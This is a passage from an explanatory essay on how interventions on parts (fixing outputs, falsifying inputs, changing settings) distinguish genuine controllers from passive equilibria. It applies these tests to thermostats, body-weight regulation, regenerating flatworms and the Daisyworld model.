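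Holding any of these three outputs fixed breaks the loop. If the outside temperature then drops to −10, the room cools by ten degrees instead of one. We can still tell the parts apart by which signals change. With the heater stuck at 1,800 watts, the thermometer's reading falls to 8 and the comparator's output rises to 12 degrees of error, but the heat output stays the same. With the comparator stuck at 2 degrees of error, the reading still falls, but the heater receives the same signal. With the thermometer stuck at 18, neither the comparator's output nor the heater's changes.

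False inputs reveal a bigger difference between the parts. A thermometer that reads one degree too high makes the room 0.9 degrees colder, and adding one degree to the signal between the thermometer and the comparator has the same effect. If electrical interference instead adds one degree to the error signal on its way to the heater, the heater at first gives out an extra 900 watts, which would warm the room by 9 degrees without the loop. But as the room warms, the thermometer's reading rises, the comparator's output falls, and the room settles only 0.9 degrees warmer. The loop therefore corrects most of a fault in the actuator but turns most of a fault in the sensor into a real change in the room's temperature.

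Parts also differ in what happens when we change their settings. Turning the comparator's dial up by one degree warms the room by 0.9 degrees, and the room still cools by only one degree when it gets ten degrees colder outside. The heater's setting is its strength, the watts it gives out per degree of error. Doubling it also warms the room by about 0.9 degrees, but the room now cools by only half a degree in the colder weather. However strong we make the heater, it never brings the room above 20 degrees. The thermometer's setting is its calibration, and shifting its scale by a degree has the same effect on the room as turning the dial a degree the other way. We can tell the thermometer from the dial by changing the room's temperature, which affects only the thermometer's signal.

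The table applies the procedure to three systems. In the candle, the part to examine is the supply of melted wax through the wick, because the flame's heat maintains that supply.

| Part | Hold its output fixed | Feed it a false input | Alter its setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in a room | The room stops resisting the weather | A reading that is too high makes the room colder | The room settles at a new temperature and resists as before |
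| Marble's bowl | The marble doesn't return | A decoy marble has no effect on the real one | The resting place moves, and so do the forces |
| Candle's wax supply | The flame still straightens after a draught | Extra heat on the wax makes the flame larger, if anything | A thicker wick gives a larger flame by bringing it more fuel |

To hold the bowl's output fixed, we would have to replace the bowl with something that pushed the marble equally hard in the same direction everywhere. The marble would then roll away, so the bowl does cause its return. But the bowl's only input is the marble's actual position. If we put a second marble on the other side as a decoy, the bowl pushes the decoy, but this doesn't move the first marble. In contrast, putting a hand on a thermostat's thermometer does change how the thermostat heats the room.

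The candle fails earlier. A gas burner's flame also recovers from a draught, even with a constant supply of gas, so the recovery doesn't require the fuel supply to respond. Warming the candle's wax with a hotplate imitates the heat of a larger flame. A controller of the flame's size would then cut the fuel, but instead more wax melts.

The tip of the wick is a harder case. If we pull the wick up, the tip burns back, whereas a fireproof wick would stay long. Touching the tip with a hot wire shortens a wick that was already the right length, much as lifting the float of Ktesibios's water clock stops the inflow. The tip therefore corrects the length of the wick. But no part stores a target length, because the tip burns back to wherever the flame's hot edge is, and a longer wick makes the flame bigger, which moves that edge outwards. Watt's governor also corrects without a stored reference value.

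### Reshaping the bowl

One could object that the bowl has a setting too. If a potter reshapes it so that its lowest point is further left, the marble comes to rest further left, just as the room settles at a new temperature when someone turns the dial. It seems arbitrary to call the dial a setting but not the shape of the bowl.

A marble in a bowl differs from a thermostat because the bowl's surface fixes both where the marble ends up and what pushes it there. The marble rests where the surface is level, so nobody can move that point without changing the forces. In the thermostat, we can change the setting or the heating alone. If an electrician disconnects the heater and turns the dial from 20 to 21, the comparator's output rises by a degree but the heating doesn't change. The electrician can also run the heater by hand without touching the dial.

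An objector could answer that the bowl's resting place and the strength of its push can be changed separately. Sliding the bowl 4 centimetres across the table moves the resting place but leaves the bowl as steep as before. Swapping it for a steeper bowl with its lowest point in the same spot strengthens the push without moving the resting place. Similarly, in the room with the tank, the temperature of the water sets the target and the metal determines how strongly the tank resists the weather.

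These examples show that being able to adjust the target and the strength independently isn't enough to make something a controller. Sliding the bowl changes the force on the marble all over the table. At the old resting place, where there used to be no push, a bowl with a radius of 20 centimetres now pushes the marble with a fifth of the marble's weight. Unlike anything in the bowl, the dial can indicate a new target before any force or flow of heat has changed.

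### Crediting a part with the goal of the whole

An obvious way to find a part's role is to ask what would happen without it. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses definitions that take this approach, counting a system as optimizing for a goal when the goal would be met less well if the system didn't exist or were scrambled at random.

By that standard, your liver would count as optimizing for money, although the money is only a side effect of keeping you alive. Without a liver you would die and stop earning, and it is hard to think of anything else your liver could do that would make you much richer. But your liver can't detect a pay cut or a false bank statement, so it can't respond to either. It does respond to insulin, a hormone the pancreas releases when blood sugar is high. An insulin injection makes the liver hold back sugar even when blood sugar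 is already too low. So one of the liver's roles is to be an actuator in the control of blood sugar.

Removing a part can also make a real controller look idle. The essay borrows the Frankfurt case, a thought experiment philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. As a similar example, suppose a room has a second heater that takes over as soon as the first one fails. Removing the first heater doesn't change the room's temperature, even though that heater had been supplying all the heat. Holding its output fixed might not change the temperature either, if the second heater makes up the shortfall. But warming the first heater's thermometer lowers that heater's output, whatever the second heater then does. So it helps to record what the part does as well as what happens to the variable.

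The mistake in the liver example is to attribute to a part a goal that belongs to the person, if it belongs to anything. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call this kind of mistake a form of the *metonymic fallacy*. Metonymy is calling something by the name of something connected with it, as when people say "the Crown" and mean the government. The fallacy is to treat a part as directed at a goal when only a larger whole is.

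Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to find out which biological things could have goals. They imagine removing a thing from its place and putting it elsewhere in its normal environment, then ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. A human gene fails because the cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. An organ fails unless a surgeon reconnects it to blood vessels and nerves. Most whole organisms pass, and so does a hive of honey bees, which beekeepers routinely move. Pieces of DNA called autonomous retrotransposons also pass, because they encode the proteins that copy them to other places in the genome.

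The answer depends on which environment we count as normal, as Bourrat and Barron admit. Fire in a dry forest would arguably pass the test too, but they apply it only to living things. They also say that passing makes something only a candidate for having a goal.

Imagining a part moved elsewhere can help us judge whether it has goals, but it doesn't tell us what role the part plays. The preoptic area of a mammal's brain would soon die if someone moved it to another part of the body, so it is a poor candidate for having goals. Yet it senses temperature and helps correct the animal's temperature. We can describe this role without saying that the area wants the animal to be warm, because a part can correct errors without having a goal of its own.

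Bourrat and Barron don't object to saying that the liver is for cleansing the blood, as long as the shorthand is useful. It can be useful because a full account of an organ might fill a book, and because guessing what something is for often suggests experiments. But the guess may also hide what is going on. Biologists once thought that worker bees served the queen, and this description hid how far the workers collectively control her.

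### Controllers spread over many parts

The opposite mistake is to deny that a system has a controller because no single part does the controlling. Suppose ten small heaters replace the large one. Each has its own thermometer and dial and gives out 90 watts per degree of error. The dials are set 0.2 degrees apart, from 19.1 to 20.9 degrees. Together the heaters keep the room at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, as the large heater did when set to 20, although none of the small ones is set to 20.

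If we warm one of the thermometers by a degree, the room cools by less than a tenth of a degree. If we hold one heater's output fixed, the room cools by 1.1 degrees in the colder weather instead of 1. An investigator who tested the parts one at a time could easily miss such small effects and conclude that the room merely settles. But if we warm all ten thermometers by a degree, the room cools by 0.9 degrees, and if we hold all ten outputs fixed, it stops counteracting the weather. We should intervene on groups of parts as well as single ones before denying that a system has a controller. The tank of water also has a vast number of parts, but no group of them has a reading of the room's temperature that we could falsify.

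The control of body temperature is spread out in a similar way if Romanovsky is right that it has no central set point.

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson makes the broader claim that a whole can be more of an agent than its parts put together. Watson measures agency by how well a system solves problems that require giving up a short-term gain for a larger one later. The knowledge needed to do this can lie in how the parts relate to one another, and the system can acquire it through experience. We could test such a claim by changing the connections between the parts without changing the parts. If the system lost its ability to solve these problems, the connections would be part of the controller.

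### Whether a goal acts on the parts

The ten heaters keep the room close to the average of their dial settings. That average isn't a part, and it is not obvious that it can cause anything. Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) argue in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* that goals are abstract variables but can still be causes. *Top-down causation* is the influence of a higher level of organization, such as an organism, on a lower one, such as its molecules.

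This account depends on a distinction between kinds of causes. A *dynamic* cause produces its effect by exchanging something physical at its own level, as when one ball sets another in motion by hitting it. A goal exchanges nothing, but it affects which dynamic causes operate. In a feedback loop, the comparator signals how far the system is from the goal, and the controller then makes another part, the performer, reduce the difference. Because the goal adds no energy, its influence violates no conservation law.

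Auletta and colleagues support this by citing an experiment on two bacteria, *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*. Both need an enzyme called RNase P, but their versions differ considerably in shape and chemistry. Researchers swapped the versions in living cells, and each worked in the other species, at least under standard growth conditions. The researchers suggested that the two versions share the essential features. Auletta and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They think the cell controls the enzymes by their results, so any version that produces the right result will work.

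Swapping the enzymes is weak evidence for control, because swapping a wooden bowl for a steel one of the same shape doesn't change where the marble comes to rest either. To show that a goal selects among the enzymes, one would also need to find the feedback that Auletta and colleagues require in their definition, for example by making a cell respond as though a working enzyme had failed.

They also agree with Bourrat and Barron that the state a controller maintains is a need of the whole organism, not of the controller, which is only a part. They think a thermostat's goal isn't its own either, because people built it in.

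Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, redescribes this sort of case in the language of dynamical systems. He groups the exact states of a system into coarser ones. For example, all the arrangements of air molecules that give a room a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees could count as one coarse state. He then represents feedback control as a rule that sends every coarse state to the desired one. Any motion of the molecules fits the rule if it always leads into the desired state.

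Ellis also describes systems whose goals change with experience. Butterfield models these by making each system's goal depend on its history. The system jumps about at random until it reaches its goal, and then it stays there. In Butterfield's words, "a goal-state is an attractor". He acknowledges that this leaves out a prominent feature of control, in which a system works out its distance from the goal and acts to reduce it. He thinks his framework could include this feature if he added more definitions.

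The three interventions test whether any part of a system corrects errors along the way, which Butterfield's models do not describe. His rule for feedback control also fits a marble in a bowl, if we take the bottom as the desired state, and his random search fits a marble on a shaken tray that eventually drops into a hole. In both cases, his models describe only where the system ends up. This is no objection to his project, since he offers only a partial description, but nobody should cite it as proof that a goal is nothing more than an attractor.

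Butterfield also doesn't deny that higher levels contain causes. He endorses a test by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which one state causes another if changing the first, while holding fixed anything that affects both, changes the second. Some philosophers object that the microscopic state underneath is the real cause. Shapiro and Sober reply that we can't sensibly ask what would happen if the higher-level state changed and the microscopic state stayed the same, because the microscopic state guarantees the higher-level one. Ellis (2023), in *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, also defines a cause as something that makes a difference, so his view and Butterfield's are closer than they first appear.

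By this standard the average setting of the ten dials is a cause. We can raise the average by one degree by turning every dial up by one degree, or five of them up by two. The room warms by 0.9 degrees either way, so its temperature depends on the average and not on which dials we turn. But we can change the average only by turning dials, and each heater responds only to its own dial. It is therefore misleading to say that the average acts "downwards" on the heaters if this suggests an influence beyond that of the dials. With a single thermostat there is even less reason to speak of levels, because the reference value is in the dial, which is just another part.

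### Direction from outside the part

Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that a larger physical structure, which they call a *field*, always guides a goal-directed thing from outside. Their main example is a bacterium that swims towards food. As the food spreads through the water, it is more concentrated nearer its source, and this gradient is the field. Without it, the bacterium has no direction, since nothing inside it indicates which way the food lies. The bacterium gets back on course after it bumps into a grain of sand because the gradient is there wherever the bump leaves it.

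Fields can also lie inside an organism. Hormones from the thyroid gland spread through the body and affect the brain region that helps control the thyroid. Babcock and McShea count this loop as goal-directed because it maintains a steady state. They also accept that a ball rolling down a funnel is "to some degree teleological", because it reaches the bottom from many starting points and after small knocks. A ball in a tight tube is not, because it has almost no room to deviate.

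Babcock and McShea are right that a controller needs something to sense. But a field supplies only the input, and the controller's internal arrangement determines how it responds. A torpedo, for example, may steer toward a ship by comparing the sound at microphones on its left and right. If someone crosses the two microphones' wires, it steers away from the same ship. Babcock and McShea agree that internal mechanisms are crucial, but deny that these mechanisms provide the guidance.

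Crossing the torpedo's wires changes neither the ship's sound nor the force of the torpedo's engine. A ball in a funnel has no wires to cross, so to make it rise out we would have to change the forces on it, for instance by replacing it with a helium balloon. On this theory the ball and the torpedo differ mainly in how much freedom they have, but these interventions show that they also work differently. The theory also leaves open which part of the thyroid loop, if any, compares the hormone level with a reference value. A physiologist would have to interfere with each part separately to find out.

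### Actions with different consequences

The three interventions can show that a part corrects errors, but not why it is there. The heater that a storm assembled in a scrapyard corrects errors, but nothing put it there for that purpose. Saying that a part is *there to* correct an error is therefore a claim about its origin as well as how it works.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to recognise agents, including artificial ones, from experiments. It defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, since it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

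In one example, a mouse on ice tries to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it heads right and 30% if it heads left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, a mouse that has had time to learn this should head left in order to end up on the right. If someone then arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

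Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies the agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent always does what is best for its goal and can respond to each change the experimenter makes. Real animals don't always do this, so a mouse may still want the cheese even if it fails to adjust to a change.

The procedure can also assign different goals to different parts of a system. One of the paper's examples is a learning program with two parts. The *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* chooses the action with the best prediction. If actions start to have different effects on the world, the critic has to change its predictions, but the actor changes its choices only because the critic's predictions have changed. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to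 act on those predictions. Neither has the reward as its goal, although the program as a whole acts to obtain it. Someone who modelled only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the reward.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test by itself, because if it were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would still run it when the room was cold. But if its designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They think that simple agents often get much of their directedness from the process that creates them.

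If the test includes the process that created a part, it helps explain why the part is there, but it also passes parts that correct no error. A potter who makes a bowl to keep marbles in the middle of a table would have made a different shape if marbles rolled uphill. The bowl and potter together therefore pass, although the bowl corrects no error. The scrapyard heater fails even when we include the storm, because the storm would have blown the same way whatever the heater did to the shed. To say that a part is there to correct an error, we need evidence from interventions that it corrects the error and evidence from its history that it is there for that reason.

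Sweat glands meet both requirements. Warming the preoptic area of the brain can set off sweating in a body that isn't too hot, so the glands are actuators in a loop with a sensor. In very humid air, sweat hardly evaporates, but people go on sweating heavily. The glands by themselves don't adjust when sweating does little to cool the body. Natural selection does respond to consequences, though over many generations. If sweating had always warmed the body, animals that sweated in the heat would have fared worse than those that didn't, and we probably wouldn't have inherited the response.

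## Applying the tests to body weight, regeneration and a model planet

Researchers still disagree about why a person's weight stays roughly steady, whether a flatworm that regrows its head follows a stored plan, and whether plants could regulate the temperature of a planet. All three systems return to an earlier state after some disturbances, so each has an attractor. We need the later tests to find out whether any of them also has a controller.

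### Why a steady weight proves little

*Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) reports that most adults' weight fluctuates by less than 5%. People who diet usually regain what they lost. In 1953 G. C. Kennedy suggested that the body works like a thermostat. In this *set-point model*, fat gives off a signal, the brain compares the signal with a target, and any difference changes how much the person eats and how much energy the body uses.

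The main alternative is the *settling-point model*, which *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) illustrates with a lake. Rain fills the lake, and its level settles as the bathtub's did. In the body, food is the inflow and energy use is the outflow. A heavier body uses more energy because it has more tissue to keep alive and carry around, so weight changes until the energy used equals the energy eaten.

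A close match between the energy people eat and the energy they use doesn't by itself show that body weight has a set point, though people often argue that it does. A lake whose level is steady loses exactly as much water as it gains, with no control at all. In people the match can be very close. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe who gains half a kilogram in a year has eaten only 0.27% more energy than he used.

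Regaining weight after a diet proves just as little. When dieters go back to their old meals, the food supplies more energy than their lighter bodies use, so their weight climbs back to where it was. Both models also predict that people will regain weight when they stop taking a weight-loss drug, and *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* reports that this typically happens with liraglutide.

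### A loss the patient doesn't notice

The two models differ on what a lasting disturbance does. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, estimates that energy use falls by about 25 kcal a day for each kilogram lost. Suppose a person starts losing 250 kcal a day without noticing and keeps eating the same meals. Their weight falls until their body uses 250 kcal a day less, which happens once they have lost about 10 kilograms.

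Now suppose they also eat 100 kcal a day more for every kilogram they have lost. Each kilogram then makes up 125 kcal, so their weight stops falling after 2 kilograms. They are eating 200 kcal a day more than before and using 50 less. In general,

final weight loss = hidden loss / (25 + k)

where k is the extra eating per kilogram lost. Appetite plays the same part here as the heater under proportional control, and it too leaves a lasting error.

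The diabetes drug canagliflozin makes it possible to try this on people. It causes the kidneys to pass sugar into the urine, and patients don't directly notice the energy they lose. Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016), in *How strongly does appetite counter weight loss?*, studied 153 patients who took it during a 52-week placebo-controlled trial. They calculated how much each patient was eating from changes in the patient's weight. Intake rose by about 100 kcal a day per kilogram lost, more than three times the fall in energy use.

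Because the loss was hidden, the patients had little reason to eat more out of a feeling of deprivation. Such feelings complicate the best-known older evidence, the Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues reported in 1950. Volunteers of normal weight lived on very little food until they had lost a quarter of their weight. When they could eat freely again, they gained weight rapidly, which suggests that they overate. Under the settling-point model, they would have just returned to their old meals. A later analysis found that their response to having their food restricted accounted for as much of the overeating as their loss of fat and muscle did.

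The weakness of the canagliflozin study is that nobody measured food intake, so an error in the estimated energy use would have caused an error in the estimated appetite. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition*, a review of this class of drugs, warns against treating inferred intake as measured appetite. It also reports that a similar drug, empagliflozin, produced no consistent change in gut hormones or self-reported hunger in a 24-week trial. Polidori worked for the company that sponsored the canagliflozin trial.

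The gap between predicted and actual weight loss is harder to explain away. *Exploring the disconnect* reports that patients on empagliflozin lost about 3 kilograms, although the sugar they lost in their urine predicted a loss of about 11. By the end, they were consuming about 270 kcal a day more than before, or 90 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, which is close to the estimate for canagliflozin.

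The same review describes experiments in mice that nearly hold a part's output fixed. Mice on canagliflozin ate about 40% more and didn't lose weight. When experimenters kept their food constant, they lost weight, so the extra eating was what had opposed the disturbance.

The speed of recovery also counts against a purely passive explanation. Hall gives a formula for the time in which weight covers 63% of the distance to its new level:

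time = energy in a kilogram of body weight / (25 + k)

A kilogram of body weight is commonly taken to store about 7,700 kcal. This gives a time constant of 308 days without any appetite response, and 64 days with Hall's estimate of a response of 95 kcal a day per kilogram. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which people overate for six weeks, then ate as they liked for another six and lost 55% of what they had gained. The formula predicts a loss of 13% without the appetite response and 48% with it. Some of the early loss was probably water, so the closeness of the 48% prediction may be partly luck, but the 13% prediction is far too low.

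### Fooling the fat sensor

Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to the amount of fat in the body, and leptin acts on the brain to reduce appetite. Speakman and colleagues describe people with a mutation that disables the leptin gene, who eat enormous amounts and become extremely obese. Their brains respond as a thermostat would if its thermometer were stuck at a low reading. Appetite control therefore depends on a signal of body fat that can be wrong, whereas the lake depends on no such signal.

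Falsifying the signal in the other direction has much less effect. In one trial that Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite, injections raised people's leptin to 19 times the level in a comparison group, but weight loss was moderate at best and varied widely. Leptin evidently signals a shortage of fat more effectively than an excess.

The history of weight gain suggests the same imbalance. A working group for the UK Department of Health put average weight gain at 6.7 kilograms over ten years. If only energy use opposed the gain, eating about 170 kcal a day more would eventually produce it. If appetite also fell by 95 kcal a day for every kilogram gained, whatever drove people to eat more would have to add about 800 kcal a day to offset that fall and still produce the gain. Either the body opposes gains much more weakly than losses, or the level it treats as normal has risen.

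### Whether the body has a target weight

An appetite that corrects weight loss doesn't have to contain a target weight. Hall's model adds a steady push, P, to the appetite response:

change in intake = −P − k × change in weight

For people on a strict diet, Hall's best fit was a push of 830 kcal a day and a k of 82 kcal a day per kilogram. But −830 − 82 × (change in weight) equals 82 × (−10.1 − change in weight), so the diet could equally have lowered a set point by about 10 kilograms. As with Watt's governor, we can't tell from measurements of weight and intake which description is true of the machinery.

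Hall fitted the same equation to the average weight curves for two drugs and an operation. The values in the last two columns of the table come from the simple formula for final weight loss, so they only approximate the full model.

| Treatment | Push, kcal a day | k, kcal a day per kg | Final loss, kg | Final loss if k were 95, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diet | 830 | 82 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Semaglutide | 1,300 | 49 | 17.6 | 10.8 |
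| Tirzepatide | 1,560 | 48 | 21.4 | 13.0 |
| Gastric bypass | 3,600 | 58 | 43.4 | 30.0 |

Hall concludes that the drugs and the surgery weaken the appetite response as well as pushing against it. Weight takes about two years to level off on these treatments, and in the model only a weaker response (a smaller k) can make it take much longer. The conclusion is plausible but not secure, because the plateau would also be delayed if the push kept strengthening after the dose stopped rising.

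Speakman and Hall (2023) describe a theory that puts the set point and the passive equilibrium on one scale, from high gain to low gain. The theory describes how weight behaves well, but it can't settle whether a reference value exists. A nail strongly resists disturbances without a reference value, while a feeble thermostat has one and still resists only weakly. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* shows how a body could regulate fat without a reference value. One curve gives how much fat a person ends up with at each level of eating, and another gives how much they choose to eat at each level of fat. Fat settles where the curves cross, without the body having to store that level.

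More fundamentally, Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues say that nobody knows which quantity the body regulates. It could be fat, muscle, the carbohydrate stored in liver and muscle, or the weight pressing on the legs. Without knowing the quantity, we can't say what a stored target for it would look like.

The number of fat cells a person has is one candidate for a reference value. *Perspectives on human adipose tissue* argues for a set point that depends partly on this number. The cells shrink when someone loses weight, but their number stays the same, as a reference value should. If each cell's signal depended on its size, the signal would reflect total fat divided by the number of cells, which is a kind of comparison. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the number of cells without changing total fat, and see whether appetite changed.

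Speakman favours a model with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the body acts to regain weight, above the upper one it acts to lose weight, and in between it does little. This resembles the house with a heater set to 19 degrees and an air conditioner set to 21. On this model, the upper threshold drifted upwards in some families after our ancestors stopped being easy prey, so people in those families can gain a lot of weight before their bodies act to lose it. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* notes that how the body enforces an upper limit is completely unknown.

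An experiment in which very thin and obese people both went without food could help decide between one set point and two thresholds. Both groups should respond similarly if there is a single set point, but the thin should respond more strongly if there are two thresholds, because only they would be below the lower one. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues point out that many obese people struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, which is hard to explain with two thresholds because these people should be far above the lower one. But their difficulty may come partly from knowing that they are on a diet. People who ate freely from a diet low in ultra-processed food lost about 2% of their weight in two weeks with no apparent change in appetite.

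Human appetite very probably corrects weight loss, because the evidence includes a hidden disturbance, an opposing response and a signal that can be false. The evidence that the body corrects weight gain is weaker. It is not known whether the body stores a target weight, but a single fixed target looks unlikely.

### Flatworms with two heads

A planarian is a small flatworm that can regrow almost any missing part. If someone cuts off its head and tail, the middle piece grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back, and then stops. Fallon Durant, Michael Levin and colleagues found a way to change what the piece grows, which they described in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017).

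Researchers soaked middle pieces of worms for three days in octanol, which blocks the channels that carry electrical signals between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and the rest grew into worms that looked normal. The researchers later cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, and about a quarter of those pieces also grew two heads. Worms with two heads kept regrowing two heads when cut. The treatment had not altered the worms' DNA.

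Octanol must also have changed the three-quarters of the worms that seemed unaffected, in some way that didn't show until the next cut, because otherwise they would have regrown normally from then on. Durant and colleagues found no difference in these worms' tissues, their stem cells or the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail, but they did find a different pattern of voltage across the cells' membranes. When they used another treatment to reverse the voltage change, the worms went back to regrowing one head.

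Levin thinks that the voltage pattern stores the anatomy the worm will build, and that octanol rewrites this target, much as a person can reset a thermostat without rewiring it. A brief soak is enough to redirect the whole process, which still makes complete heads. This supports Levin's reading and means that the worm has high retargetability.

The other reading is that the worm has more than one attractor and octanol moves it from one to another. Likewise, a marble pushed over the ridge between two dips in a bowl stays in the second dip after the push ends, though nobody has given it a new target. Durant and colleagues themselves call the voltage pattern a switch with several stable states. We also know of a local chemical switch between head and tail. Silencing a single gene, for the protein β-catenin, makes a cut worm grow a head where its tail should be.

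The worms that only look normal are difficult for both readings. A marble balanced on the ridge would soon roll off, but these worms stay as they are until someone cuts them. The attractor reading therefore has to give them a stable state of their own, from which a cut can lead to either body. If the worms are instead regenerating toward a target, it is hard to say what target would produce two heads a quarter of the time.

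These worms also raise a problem for the idea of a comparison. If the altered pattern is a plan that sometimes specifies two heads, a worm with one head may already differ from its plan, yet it doesn't grow a second head until someone cuts it. Injury might switch the comparison on, just as a heating system can stay off until someone needs it, but this explanation requires separate evidence.

The two readings can both be true. If a thermostat had a rocker switch marked 16 and 20 instead of a dial, the switch would have two stable positions and would also hold the reference value. The important question is whether the worm compares its present anatomy with the stored pattern. We could test this by giving it a false signal about its anatomy.

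Suppose a finished head gives off some signal, and an experimenter applies it to the rear wound of a worm that regrows two heads. If the worm compares its body with a target, it should respond as if the second head were already there and not build one, while its voltage pattern stays the same. Once the signal is removed, the worm should detect that a head is missing and start to grow it. If the signal has instead flipped a switch, the wound should keep growing a tail after the signal is gone. Experimenters could also change the voltage pattern in small steps. A range of intermediate bodies would suggest a dial with many settings, but a sudden jump from one head to two would be consistent with either a dial or a switch.

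Durant and colleagues have good evidence for a lasting switch that determines what a cut worm regrows. Calling the switch's state a target also implies a comparison, which the two-headed worms don't demonstrate. Levin may be right that it is a target, but for now "switch" is the safer description.

### Black and white daisies

The third case is Daisyworld, a planet that exists only as a set of equations, so we can see every part of it. James Lovelock had argued that life keeps the Earth habitable, and critics objected that organisms would have to plan ahead to do so. Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered with the Daisyworld model in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983).

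Only two kinds of plant live there. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight, white daisies reflect 75%, and bare ground reflects 50%. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C, can't grow below 5°C or above 40°C, and die at the same rate. Black daisies absorb more light, so they are always 10°C warmer than white ones.

When the sun is dim, only black daisies are warm enough to spread. They darken the planet, which warms it and lets white daisies grow too. As the sun brightens, the black daisies get too hot and the white ones replace them, so the planet reflects more light.

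Black daisies can first spread when sunlight reaches about 0.72 times the model's standard value. Black and white daisies live together from about 0.74 to 1.36 times that value. Over that range a bare planet would warm from about 5°C to 51°C, but Daisyworld cools from about 26°C to 19°C. White daisies then survive alone up to about 1.56, while the temperature rises again. Above that they die out, and the planet's temperature jumps from about 31°C to 62°C.

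It seems odd that a brighter sun should make the planet cooler. The reason is that the daisies hold a different temperature steady. On a scale where 1 is the fastest growth, each kind grows at a rate of

1 − (T − 22.5)²/306

where T is the temperature where it lives. Call the temperature halfway between the two kinds M, so black daisies live at M + 5 and white ones at M − 5. Subtracting their growth rates leaves

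white growth − black growth = 0.065(M − 22.5)

The ratio of white to black daisies rises when M is above 22.5 and falls when M is below it, so the ratio can stop changing only when M is exactly 22.5. This is integral control, with the ratio accumulating the error as the heater's output did. The planet's average temperature is a by-product. In the model, the darker a patch is relative to the whole planet, the warmer it is relative to the planet's average temperature. When the planet becomes whiter, both kinds of daisy therefore become warmer relative to the average, and the average must be lower to keep M at 22.5.

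The bathtub's equation also had the form of integral control, so that form isn't enough to show that the planet is directed at a goal, and we have to intervene on its parts. At standard sunlight, the planet is at about 21.8°C. If we fix the area of each kind of daisy at its value under standard sunlight and then raise the sunlight from 0.74 to 1.36 times the standard, the planet warms by about 45 degrees. If a mutation makes every daisy grow as though it were 3 degrees warmer than it is, the planet cools by about 3.4 degrees, although the mutation itself doesn't add or remove heat. If we instead raise the temperature at which each kind grows best by 3 degrees, the planet warms by about 3.4 degrees and still resists changes in sunlight.

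Daisyworld therefore behaves like the room with a thermostat under all three interventions, but no part of it stores a target for the planet's temperature or compares that temperature with anything. A single daisy's growth rate doesn't even indicate whether it is too hot or too cold, since it grows equally slowly at 17.5 and 27.5 degrees. The nearest thing to a reference value is the temperature at which all daisies grow best, and the nearest thing to a comparator is the competition between the two kinds for ground. The bacterium's tags similarly functioned as a comparator without being a separate component.

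Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, suggest Daisyworld as a candidate for the kind of regulator that Conant and Ashby described. They note that others use it as an example of *rein control*, in which two influences pull in opposite directions, as a rider's reins do. The term fits because either kind of daisy alone can oppose a change in sunlight over only part of the range.

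### Whether the daisies regulate the planet

Ecologists have long argued about whether ecosystems regulate themselves. *Regulation in ecological systems* (Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict definition of regulation by Leonardo Bich and colleagues to this question. The definition requires a dedicated subsystem that the organism produces but that works independently of the processes it controls. The subsystem must respond to specific changes in conditions, rather than to changes in the amount of its own components, by shifting the organism into a way of working that can cope with those conditions.

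Leite and colleagues looked through 14 reviews and two textbooks and found no proposal for such a subsystem in any ecosystem. Some of the cases they describe involve regulation inside single organisms, such as the salmon's kidneys, which change how they handle salt when the fish moves to the sea. Others involve feedback between populations. For example, when a herd outgrows its food supply, hunger slows its growth, but no part of the ecosystem has the function of measuring the herd's size.

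Daisyworld fails the strict definition as well. The daisies correct the temperature only by becoming more or less numerous, and their own growth depends on that temperature. A bacterium, by contrast, keeps a supply of signalling molecules for steering, and their amount doesn't change when they act.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate controllers from settling points. A household thermostat fails the definition too, because the house doesn't produce it. The definition identifies living things that have a separate part for control, but a system can correct errors without such a part, as Daisyworld does.

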